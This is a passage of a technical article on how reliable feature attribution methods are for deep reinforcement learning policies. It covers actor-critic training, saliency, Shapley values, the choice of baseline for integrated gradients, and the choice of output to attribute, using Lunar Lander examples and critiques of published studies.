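# Reliability of feature attribution methods for deep reinforcement learning policies

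## What an actor-critic agent computes and what attribution asks of it

Feature attribution methods score each input of a neural network for its part in one of the network's outputs. Most were developed for image classifiers, where the inputs are pixels and the output is a score for a label such as "dog". Researchers also apply them to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to control something, such as a video game character or a simulated robot. Researchers interpret the scores as showing which parts of an observation led the agent to act as it did. This interpretation needs evidence because the methods return scores for any network and input, even if the network is untrained. Neat scores therefore don't prove that the scores match what the network computes.

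### A lander with eight inputs

Lunar Lander is a small simulated task in which an agent steers a falling craft onto a landing pad. Gymnasium, the software library that distributes the task, documents eight numbers that the agent receives at every time step: horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, the angle, the angular velocity, and two leg contacts, each 1 if that leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. An episode might open with (0.005, 1.41, 0.51, −0.15, −0.006, −0.11, 0, 0). In this state, the craft is high up and almost directly above the pad, drifting sideways and sinking slowly, nearly upright, with both legs in the air. The agent picks one of four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine.

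In reinforcement learning, the state is the full condition of the environment. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, uses "observation" only when the agent receives partial information about the state. Gymnasium uses the term "state" for the eight numbers, and the distinction matters little for this task. It matters more in an Atari game, because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

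After each step the environment returns a reward, a single number. In Lunar Lander the reward rises as the craft gets nearer to the pad and slower, and falls with tilt. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of main engine costs 0.3, and the episode ends with an extra 100 for a safe landing or −100 for a crash. The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of all rewards from there on:

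$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

A policy, written $\pi$, maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. For the lander it could be a network that takes in the eight numbers and puts out four raw numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_4$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

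$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

A value function predicts return. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows the policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage of $a$ is the difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

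### How the critic trains the actor

An actor-critic agent learns a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) side by side. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version called A3C, and A2C is its synchronous variant. For the lander, training would go like this:

1. The current policy flies for a number of steps while the program records every observation, action and reward.
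2. For each recorded step the program adds up the discounted rewards that followed, adds the critic's prediction for the state where the recording stopped, and subtracts the critic's prediction for the step itself. The result estimates the advantage of the action: $\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$.
3. Where the estimate is positive, a gradient step makes the action more probable in that state. Where it is negative, the step makes the action less probable.
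4. The critic's weights shift to shrink the gap between its predictions and the returns that came in.

Suppose the critic predicted 120 for a state in which the craft fired its main engine, and the rewards that followed plus the critic's later prediction totaled 135. The estimated advantage is 15, so the policy becomes more likely to fire the main engine in such a state. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which keeps this scheme but reuses each batch of experience several times. To limit sudden changes in the policy, PPO removes the incentive to move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow range, which was 0.8 to 1.2 in the setting that scored best.

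In both A2C and PPO, the agent samples its actions from the policy alone, so deleting the critic after training would not change how the lander flies. Attributions for the critic's prediction therefore describe an output that does not affect the trained agent's actions. The critic does influence the policy during training, in ways that depend on whether they share layers. Mnih and colleagues had the policy and critic share every layer except the output layers, so the critic's errors helped shape the hidden features from which the policy computes its logits. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks for their simulated robots, so the critic influenced the policy only through the advantage estimates.

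Agents of the DDPG type (deep deterministic policy gradient) train the actor differently. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, built DDPG for actions that are real numbers, such as the throttle settings in Lunar Lander's continuous variant. Its actor $\mu(s)$ puts out one definite action, and its critic $Q(s,a)$ takes that action as an input next to the state. Training follows the chain rule through both networks:

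$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)} \, \nabla_\theta \mu(s)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return and $\theta$ is the actor's weights. If the critic's prediction rises as the main throttle increases from 60%, training changes the actor's weights so that it outputs more throttle. The actor learns from the slope of the critic's prediction, whereas in A2C and PPO it learns from the critic's errors. During training the agent adds random noise to the actor's output to explore, but it still picks actions without running the critic. The critic does not have to be accurate. Lillicrap and colleagues found that its estimates of return were worse on the harder tasks, but the agent still learned good policies.

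The older deep Q-network has no separate actor. The network predicts $Q$ for every action and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction, so explaining the predictions comes much closer to explaining the behaviour than it does in an actor-critic agent.

### Three ways to score an input

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a vector $\phi(f, x)$ that divides credit for one output $f(x)$ among the features of the input $x$. For the lander, the vector has eight entries. The output has to be a single number, and an actor-critic agent has several that could be used: the logit for the main engine, the probability of firing it, the difference between two logits, or the critic's prediction. The attributions can differ depending on which output is used. For example, the probability of firing the main engine may rise only because the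 logits of the other three actions have dropped, and an attribution for the main engine's logit would not reflect that cause.

The simplest score is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel counts, and approximated a deep network near one particular image by a linear model of the same kind. The weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the output:

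$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Gradient attribution measures how fast the output changes when input $i$ changes by a tiny amount and the other inputs stay fixed. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) applied it to game-playing agents in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and in that setting it is called Jacobian saliency. A saliency map shows the attributions for an image as a heatmap over that image.

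Lunar Lander shows two limits of the gradient. First, its eight inputs are in inconsistent units. According to Gymnasium, with the default settings the horizontal position must be multiplied by 10 and the angular velocity by 2.5 to make the units consistent. If an input is divided by 10 and the weights that read it are multiplied by 10, the network's output stays the same but the gradient for that input becomes ten times as large. A ranking of the eight raw gradients therefore partly reflects the choice of scale. Second, the leg contacts are always 0 or 1, but the gradient measures the effect of a tiny fraction of a contact. The agent never encountered such fractional values in training, and nothing constrained its output on them.

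Perturbation saliency makes a larger change and looks at what happens. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, turned to it because Jacobian maps of Atari agents were hard to interpret, and because a step along the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images. They blurred a small round patch of the current frame, ran the network again, and computed

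$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the vector of logits, $I_{1:t}$ the frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ the same frames with the patch around pixel $(i,j)$ blurred in the last one. The score measures how far the policy's logits move when the network loses the detail in that patch. Putting the critic's prediction in place of the logits gives a second map, for the value.

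Two features of the formula affect how to read these maps. Adding the same constant to all logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a patch can score high even if blurring it doesn't change the probability of any action. The method also blurs only the latest frame, while these agents had a recurrent memory of earlier ones. When Greydanus and colleagues saw almost no saliency on an approaching ball in Pong, they concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictable motion and barely needed to look at the ball. The map is consistent with that explanation, but it would look much the same if the policy depended heavily on the ball's position and got it from memory.

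The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payoff among players. Let $v(C)$ be the payoff that a group $C$ out of all $n$ players obtains. The share of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

with $F$ the set of all players. It measures how much $i$ adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the players could arrive. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties hold 49 seats each, a third holds 2, and a vote needs a majority. No party can pass anything alone and any two can, so whichever party joins second turns defeat into victory. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders. All three get a third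 of the credit, the party with 2 seats included.

For a policy, the players are features, and $v(C)$ is the network's output when only the features in $C$ are known. Eight features make 256 groups, few enough to evaluate them all. The shares add up exactly to the output with every feature known minus the output with none known. But a network with eight inputs cannot run on five, so someone must choose values for the missing three, for example values independent of the known features or values likely given them. Integrated gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input, requires a similar choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that the scores are meaningful only relative to them.

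### Three meanings of "the policy uses this feature"

People who say that the lander's policy uses the leg contacts may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean input dependence, that the network's output changes when one changes the contact number in the vector and leaves the other seven numbers as they are. They may mean dependence of behaviour on the world, which one would check by setting the simulated craft on the ground, letting the simulator work out all eight numbers, and watching whether the craft flies differently. Or they may mean internal representation, that some pattern of activity in the hidden layers tracks whether a leg is touching the ground.

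These can easily occur separately. A policy network whose weights on both contact inputs are zero has no input dependence on them, but its behaviour still changes at touchdown because height and vertical velocity change at the same moment and the network uses both. In an agent whose policy and critic share their hidden layers, a hidden unit that tracks contact would help the critic to predict return, since a contact earns 10 points. The policy's output weights might ignore that unit, in which case the network represents contact internally but the representation has no effect on any action.

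Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), who surveyed 46 published claims based on saliency maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, make a related distinction between two kinds of intervention on a game. Some interventions change pixels without changing the game's state. Adversarial noise, which changes a network's output but is imperceptible to people, is the extreme case. Other interventions change the game's state and have the game render a new, valid frame. Atrey and colleagues point out that saliency methods mostly use the first kind, while the claims people base on the maps are about things in the game, such as a ball or a tunnel through a wall of bricks.

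Input dependence, behaviour and internal representation need different tests. Masking tests overwrite inputs to examine input dependence, while experiments that rearrange the game examine behaviour. Evidence about internal representation has to come from inside the network. Showing that a representation exists takes less evidence than showing that the policy's output depends on it. To test that dependence, researchers edit activations or weights.

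### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. The two properties are independent, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse them, since a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst kind.

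In work on agents, it is easy to mistake a plausible map for a faithful one. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) presents Jacobian maps for a policy and a critic trained on a shooting task and on a task of collecting medical kits. The maps highlight the area around the monster in the first task and around a corner with medical kits in the second, and the paper takes this as a sign that the network has learned to look at "reasonable regions". These regions are where a person would look, but nobody blurred the monster or moved the kits to see whether the agent acted differently. Simonyan and colleagues could test their maps against the boxes that image datasets provide around objects. They turned the maps into object locations and got 46.4% of the test images wrong, against 29.9% for a winning system trained on such boxes. But boxes record where people see the object, so a network that recognised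 boats by the water around them would score badly on this test even if its map were perfectly faithful.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more strictly. An attribution is faithful relative to a stated family of interventions if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how those interventions affect the output, and if the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. Most attributions for agents would fail the training condition. An Atari agent, for example, has never played with a blurred patch in its frame, so its output for such a frame may be an accident. The training condition may be too strict to apply to every use, but it addresses a real weakness, because a change in output caused by an off-distribution input may reveal little about how the network handles the inputs it normally gets.

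Attribution scores can also pass a faithfulness test without settling what explains a policy's decisions. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied three attribution methods to a policy that plans vehicle routes stop by stop. Disturbing the stop with the highest gradient score changed the policy's decision in about half of all steps. Averaged over the six versions of the policy, the three methods' results on this test were within 0.02 of one another, yet the methods disagreed about which kind of feature drove the decisions. A researcher who had run and tested only one method would have had no reason to doubt its explanation.

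### What is harder about agents

Unlike an image classifier, an agent's policy helps produce the observations on which it trains and on which researchers later examine it. A competent lander policy rarely turns the craft upside down, so its outputs for such states are based on at most a few crashes early in training. The policy also creates correlations among its own inputs. If it always brakes on the way down, height and vertical speed fall together in every recorded flight, and researchers cannot tell from the recordings alone which of the two the network uses.

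Actions also have consequences that a single decision does not reveal. A slight change in engine use at the top of the descent can decide where the craft lands, while a large change in the logits may be corrected a moment later. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) measured how much this matters for robot policies that take in images and language. It ranked blocks of input information by importance, deleted the top-ranked ones, and ran the whole task again from the same starting point. Its own ranking, which also comes from re-running the task, scored 0.81 for loss of success, compared with 0.67 for a ranking by the immediate change in the action and 0.28 for a random ranking. The test somewhat favors the paper's own method because it resembles the way that method computes its scores. Still, the immediate change in the action was clearly informative, though it also clearly missed something. In the reverse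 test, which kept only the top-ranked blocks, no method scored above 0.10, so a handful of important inputs was seldom enough to do the task.

An attribution map also depends on which of the agent's outputs it explains. Wang and colleagues drew two maps for one network playing Enduro, a car racing game. The map for the value output highlighted the horizon, where new cars appear, and the score display. The map for the advantages, which are all this agent needs to choose an action, highlighted mainly cars directly in front. Greydanus and colleagues likewise found that the most salient regions for the actor were in general very different from those for the critic. In Space Invaders, a target became salient for the actor while the agent was taking aim, but for the critic only once the shot was under way and the reward was near.

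Beechey and colleagues divide what an attribution can explain into behaviour (the action taken), outcomes (the return the agent collects) and predictions (the return the critic expects). They argue that earlier studies applying Shapley values to agents often left unclear which of these they were explaining, and that none explained outcomes.

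## Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

A gradient can be zero for an input that the output depends on heavily. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) gives the example of a one-input network that computes $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the network's only input gets an attribution of zero. Researchers call this saturation, and it is common in policies because the softmax flattens as a policy becomes more certain. The derivative of an action's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. If the lander's policy is almost certain to fire the main engine, the gradients of that probability tend to be small for all eight inputs.

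Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, gets around saturation by adding up gradients along a route. The route starts at a baseline input $x'$ and runs in a straight line to the actual input $x$, so that its points are $x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ for $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If $\partial_i f$ stands for the partial derivative of the output with respect to input $i$, the chain rule gives the rate at which the output changes along this route:

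$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(x(\alpha)) = \sum_i \partial_i f(x(\alpha))\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one input. The attribution for input $i$ is the integral of its term:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f(x(\alpha))\, d\alpha$$

The integral of the left side is the total change in the output, so the attributions must add up to it:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x; x') = f(x) - f(x')$$

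This property is called completeness. In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over $k$ evenly spaced points. Sarpong and Commey put the usual number at 20 to 300, while *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses 500 for an image classifier. Completeness provides a check on the approximation, because the attributions should sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. If the gap is large, the program needs more points. A small gap means that the approximation has converged, but it is not evidence that the baseline was a good choice, because completeness holds for every baseline.

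### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Besides completeness, Sarpong and Commey list five:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this in the saturated example.
- Dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
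- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however differently their layers work.
- Linearity: the attribution for a weighted sum of two outputs is the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Symmetry: if the function treats two features interchangeably, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

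The case for integrated gradients then has two steps. First, Friedman proved in 2004, for the problem of dividing a shared cost, that only path methods and their weighted averages satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. A path method integrates gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. The second step uses symmetry to choose among the paths. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), a path that raises $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second gives all the credit to $x_2$, since raising $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is still 0. The opposite order gives all the credit to $x_1$. The straight line gives each one half, as symmetry requires.

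The straight line is the only single path that satisfies symmetry, but averages over several paths can satisfy it too. Averaging the two orders also gives one half each, and this average is the Shapley value with (0, 0) standing in for missing features. Sarpong and Commey add that several sets of axioms lead to the straight line, but that each of these results fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

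The axioms also leave the baseline open. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) distinguishes the effect of the baseline from that of the path. The baseline $x'$ determines the sum of the attributions, $f(x) - f(x')$. The path can only move credit from one feature to another, and only when the features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. If $f$ is a sum of separate functions of each input, every path gives the same attributions.

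### One thrust command and several baselines

Suppose a simplified lander sets its thrust by the rule

$$f = \max(0,\, -v - 0.5h)$$

where $h$ is height and $v$ is vertical velocity, which is negative when the craft is falling. A faster fall calls for more thrust and a greater height for less. At $h = 0.4$ and $v = -0.8$ the thrust is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$.

One possible baseline is a craft at rest on the ground, with $h = 0$ and $v = 0$, where the thrust is 0. The rule is active along the whole path from this baseline to the actual state, so the gradient is −1 for velocity and −0.5 for height. The attribution is $(-0.8 - 0)(-1) = +0.8$ for velocity and $(0.4 - 0)(-0.5) = -0.2$ for height. These sum to 0.6, the full difference in thrust between the two states.

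Another possible baseline is a craft falling at the same speed but higher up, with $h = 1.0$ and $v = -0.8$, where the commanded thrust is 0.3. The attribution is then $(-0.8 + 0.8)(-1) = 0$ for velocity and $(0.4 - 1.0)(-0.5) = +0.3$ for height. These sum to 0.3, which again equals the difference in commanded thrust, $0.6 - 0.3$.

Both attributions are complete and correct, but height lowers thrust in the first and raises it in the second because the baselines differ. The first baseline is a craft at rest on the ground, which would use no thrust. Compared with that, the craft uses a thrust of 0.6 because it is falling fast, and its height reduces the thrust somewhat. The second baseline is a craft higher up at the same speed, which would use only 0.3, so the whole increase is due to the lower height. Velocity gets zero in the second attribution only because that comparison holds it fixed,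 even though the controller depends strongly on it.

Other baselines give other splits:

| Baseline | Thrust at baseline | Velocity | Height | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest on the ground ($h=0$, $v=0$) | 0 | +0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Same speed, higher up ($h=1$, $v=-0.8$) | 0.30 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hovering high up ($h=1$, $v=0$) | 0 | +0.44 | +0.16 | 0.60 |
| Hovering halfway ($h=0.5$, $v=0$) | 0 | +0.56 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
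| Average of the attributions for "on the ground" and "high up" | 0 | +0.62 | −0.02 | 0.60 |

For the craft hovering high up, the rule gives zero thrust over the first 5/11 of the route. Both gradients are zero there, so each input receives credit only over the remaining 6/11. The number of points used to approximate the integral also matters. With five points, at $\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1, the attributions sum to 0.66 instead of 0.60. With a hundred points, they sum to 0.605.

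In the last row, height's attribution for thrust is close to zero because its negative score against the ground baseline nearly cancels its positive score against the high-hover baseline. A small score averaged over baselines can therefore hide two sizeable effects.

The path also matters here, because the maximum makes height and velocity interact. Starting from the ground, a path that changes height first gives height 0 and velocity +0.6, since extra height can't reduce a thrust that is already zero. Changing velocity first gives height −0.2 and velocity +0.8. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving −0.1 and +0.7, which differs from the integrated gradients result for the same baseline. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the straight line as a shortcut through the many paths that the Shapley value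 takes into account.

### What a baseline means for an agent

The formula multiplies each average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, so a feature that equals its baseline scores zero however the network uses it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates this with a medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal, a baseline of zeros gives blood sugar no importance. Similarly, the black parts of a killer whale score zero against a black baseline image. In a video game, an agent might steer towards a black gap in a wall, and a black baseline would give the gap's pixels no credit.

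A vector of zeros is a common default baseline. In Lunar Lander, where the pad is at (0, 0), it represents an upright craft sitting motionless on the pad with neither leg touching the ground, a state the agent will be in for an instant at most. With this baseline, the two leg-contact inputs receive attributions of exactly zero throughout the flight. A policy might well depend on the absence of contact, for example by keeping its engines running until a leg touches down, but the attributions could not show this.

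Many training programs normalise observations by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. A zero vector then represents the average observation so far. Because that average changes during training, attributions from two stages of training may refer to different baselines. The average is a less extreme baseline than a craft on the pad, but it need not be a possible state. If a leg touches the ground in 30% of recorded steps, the average contact value is 0.3, although the value at any one step is either 0 or 1. If the craft approaches from both the left and the right, its average position is in the middle, where it may seldom have been. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about mean states that a system never reaches. It used the mean as the baseline for a model of the Lorenz-63 system, whose state circles around two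 lobes, and every variable scored low near the centre. Low scores are likely there because the formula has little difference to distribute when a state is close to the baseline.

For an agent, the baseline can be the state at the start of an episode, an option that image classifiers lack. The agent actually encounters this state, and the question is easy to put into words: which changes since the start make the agent act differently now? The drawback is that some features, such as distance to a goal, move steadily away from their starting values as the task proceeds. Because the distance's difference from the baseline grows throughout the episode, its score may grow too, even if the network's sensitivity to distance stays the same.

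A distribution of baselines avoids dependence on one reference state. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, draws a baseline $x'$ from a distribution $D$ and a random point on the route to the input, multiplies the gradient at that point by $x_i - x'_i$, and averages over many draws. The result estimates the average of integrated gradients over the baselines:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x')\right]$$

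The attributions then add up to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baselines. For the lander, $D$ could be a sample of states from recorded flights, much like the background data that Shapley estimators use. No single feature value then automatically gets an attribution of zero. A leg contact of 0, for example, can get a positive or negative attribution because some of the sampled states have a contact of 1. But the attributions now depend on the choice of recordings. A skilled policy's own flights contain few crashes, so using them as baselines compares each state with normal, successful flying. If researchers compare two agents using each agent's own recordings, the two sets of attributions have different baselines.

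*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* finds a weakness in each of several other baselines for images. A blurred copy of the image favours fine detail, since blurring hardly changes large smooth areas. The image farthest from the input still carries a lot of information about it, so it is a poor stand-in for missing input. With random noise, some pixels will happen to match the input and score close to zero, which is a reason to average over several draws.

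The best recent comparison of baselines and paths comes from image classifiers. Kavak and Wachinger tested methods that replace the straight line with a curved path from an image generator, on three datasets and two kinds of network. Because these methods change both the baseline and the path, the study varied one at a time. Replacing the curved paths with straight lines between the same endpoints maintained or improved attribution quality. A straight line from a single random-noise baseline matched or beat the generator-based methods. Averaging over several noise baselines ranked first among fifteen methods on seven of nine measures. This is good evidence that baselines deserve more attention than paths. Noise baselines may not carry over to agents with a few physical inputs, because eight independent random numbers, for example, would rarely describe a physically possible state of a lander.

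### Neutral baselines and reporting rules

Some researchers have looked for a general criterion for a neutral baseline, and one idea is to define neutrality by the model's output instead of its input. *FRInGe* (2026) describes the argument that "no information" should mean maximum entropy in the output distribution, where the model assigns equal probability to every option. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, similarly argues that to explain why a model's output differs from its usual one, the input should be compared with background data made up of real observations whose predictions are near the usual one.

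For the lander, a maximum-entropy baseline would be a state in which the policy gives each of its four actions a probability of 25%. This is appealing because the attributions would then explain the change from equal probabilities to the policy's preferred action. But equal probabilities do not always mean that the state lacks information. Small differences in speed may matter a great deal in that state, or all four actions may lead to much the same return. A critic does not output action probabilities, so it would need a different criterion, such as the average predicted return. A DDPG actor, which outputs a single action, would also need a different criterion.

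Requiring a neutral output also does not determine a unique baseline. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the function $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6$, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. The choice among the three hardly matters for a function of one input, since completeness assigns the whole output to that input, but it does matter with two inputs. In the table above, three baseline states give zero thrust and a total attribution of 0.60, yet the attribution to height is −0.20, +0.04 or +0.16 depending on the baseline.

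Liu and colleagues propose a set of baselines instead. Their method starts from a default input, copies randomly chosen features of the actual input into it, and averages integrated gradients over many such mixtures. In GridWorld, a simulated maze, the results came close to the proportions of the Shapley values. Agreement with another attribution method is weaker evidence than agreement with a network's behaviour. Their method also still requires a choice of default input.

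If no baseline is right for every purpose, researchers can instead state which one they used and why. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* suggests that the explicit baseline in integrated gradients may be an advantage because it makes clear which question the attribution answers. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, based on five choices that vary between methods: how to represent a missing feature, what reference to compare with, what path to follow, what distribution of perturbed inputs to use, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. Kavak and Wachinger ask for experiments as well as disclosure. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new path test the baseline, its pairing with the input, and the curve of the path separately, against straight lines and random baselines. Such rules would let a reader tell which comparison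 an attribution describes, though they cannot make the attribution faithful.

### The output to attribute

Sarpong and Commey define the output as a logit for problems with several classes, as do Kavak and Wachinger. This is a risky default for a policy, because adding the same amount $c(s)$ to every logit leaves the policy unchanged, even if the amount varies with the state. The addition multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, $e^{c(s)}$, which cancels.

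The attributions do change. By linearity, each logit's attribution for input $i$ increases by $\mathrm{IG}_i(c)$, the attribution for $c$ itself.

A lander has two actions, "fire" and "wait", with logits $-v - 0.5h$ and 0, where $v$ is velocity and $h$ is height. At $h = 0.4$ and $v = -0.8$, it fires with a probability of 0.65. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients on the logit for firing attributes +0.8 to velocity and −0.2 to height. A second network adds $2h$ to both logits, making them $-v + 1.5h$ and $2h$. It fires with the same probability as the first network in every state, but the attribution to height is now +0.6. This makes height look like a reason to fire, although in both networks a greater height makes firing less likely.

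Implementation invariance does not remove this ambiguity, because the two networks compute different logits even though they define the same policy. Training doesn't remove it either, because the policy objectives of A2C and PPO depend on the logits only through the probabilities and so do not determine the shared amount.

Two simple targets are immune. In the difference between two logits, $z_a - z_b$, the shared amount cancels, and both networks give velocity +0.8 and height −0.2. The log-probability $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is immune too. Its gradient is

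$$\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla z_a - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,\nabla z_b$$

which compares the chosen action with the average over all actions, each counted by its probability. A logit difference suits a question such as "why the main engine and not the left one?", and one has to choose the rival action. A log-probability needs no rival. The two also behave differently once the policy is nearly certain. If the probability of firing rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 in the two-action lander, the logit difference doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 while the log-probability rises by only 0.01. Attributions for the logit difference would thus give a lot of credit to inputs that hardly affect the behaviour any more.

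In a deep Q-network, an amount shared by all actions' Q-values reflects how good the state is whatever the agent does next, but it doesn't affect which action has the highest Q-value. Attributions for the highest Q-value therefore mix reasons for expecting a high return with reasons for choosing that action. Taking the difference between two Q-values removes the shared part.

Continuous actions are simpler. The DDPG actor outputs the command itself, and PPO agents for continuous control usually output the mean of a normal distribution from which they sample, so there is no softmax and no shared amount to cancel. Each command needs its own set of attributions, in the units of that command. But different commands may have the same effect in the environment. In the continuous version of Lunar Lander, the main engine stays off for any command below 0, so an input that moves the command from −0.9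 to −0.1 would get a score of +0.8 even though the engine stays off.

### Choices in published work on agents

Małota, Koperek and Funika (2023), in *Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management*, applied integrated gradients to agents that rent and release virtual machines in a simulated data centre. Each agent received seven measurements between 0 and 1, such as processor use and job queue length, and could add or remove a small, medium or large machine, or do nothing. They attributed the highest Q-value for a deep Q-network and the action it sampled for a PPO agent, but did not name a baseline.

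That omission affects one of their main examples. The PPO agent removed a large machine when the share of allocated machines was high and all the other measurements were close to zero. The allocated share received the largest attribution, and Małota and colleagues concluded that it had driven the decision. If the baseline was a vector of zeros, inputs close to zero would get scores close to zero unless the network was extremely sensitive to them, so almost any network would have produced similar attributions. The conclusion may be correct, but this attribution adds little support for it.

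They also trained a new agent without the recent waiting time of jobs, a feature with a negligible average score. The new agent performed comparably and had nearly identical attributions, so the task can be learned without that feature. The result doesn't show whether the original agent ignored it, because the new agent could have learned to rely on something else.

The drone study by He and colleagues is more explicit about its baseline. Their agent received a depth image and six numbers for position and speed, and output commands for forward speed, climbing speed and turning rate. They explained each command with approximate Shapley values instead of integrated gradients, but these need a baseline too. They chose the drone's state just after take-off, with 70 metres to go, zero speed and no obstacles in the depth image. For this input, the network commands a forward speed of 3.71 metres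 per second and a right turn of 4.15 degrees per second.

This reference makes sense for a drone that avoids obstacles, because image attributions then measure the effect of seeing an obstacle compared with a clear view. But the reference commands are not zero, and the system describes each command by comparing it with the reference. "Slow down" therefore means a command below 3.71 metres per second, whatever the drone's current speed, and a right turn of one degree per second is to the left of the reference. A reader who doesn't know the reference could easily misunderstand these explanations.

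*Deep Reinforcement Learning Explainability*, an online demonstration, applies integrated gradients to a DDPG agent in the continuous Lunar Lander. The agent lands well, with an average reward of 260.8 per episode. Users can choose a baseline of zeros or a running average. The demonstration then applies a softmax to the attributions so that they resemble probabilities, which removes their signs and breaks completeness. In the thrust example, scores of +0.8 for velocity and −0.2 for height would become 73% and 27%, and readers could not tell that height had reduced the thrust. With the other baseline, velocity's score of 0 would become 43%.

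### The trajectory as the path

*Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2020) uses integrated gradients to train a team of agents that share one reward. The paper addresses credit assignment, which is difficult here because the shared reward doesn't show whether an individual agent's action helped. During training, a central critic takes every agent's observation and action as input and predicts the team's return, $Q_{tot}$. The method divides this prediction among the agents.

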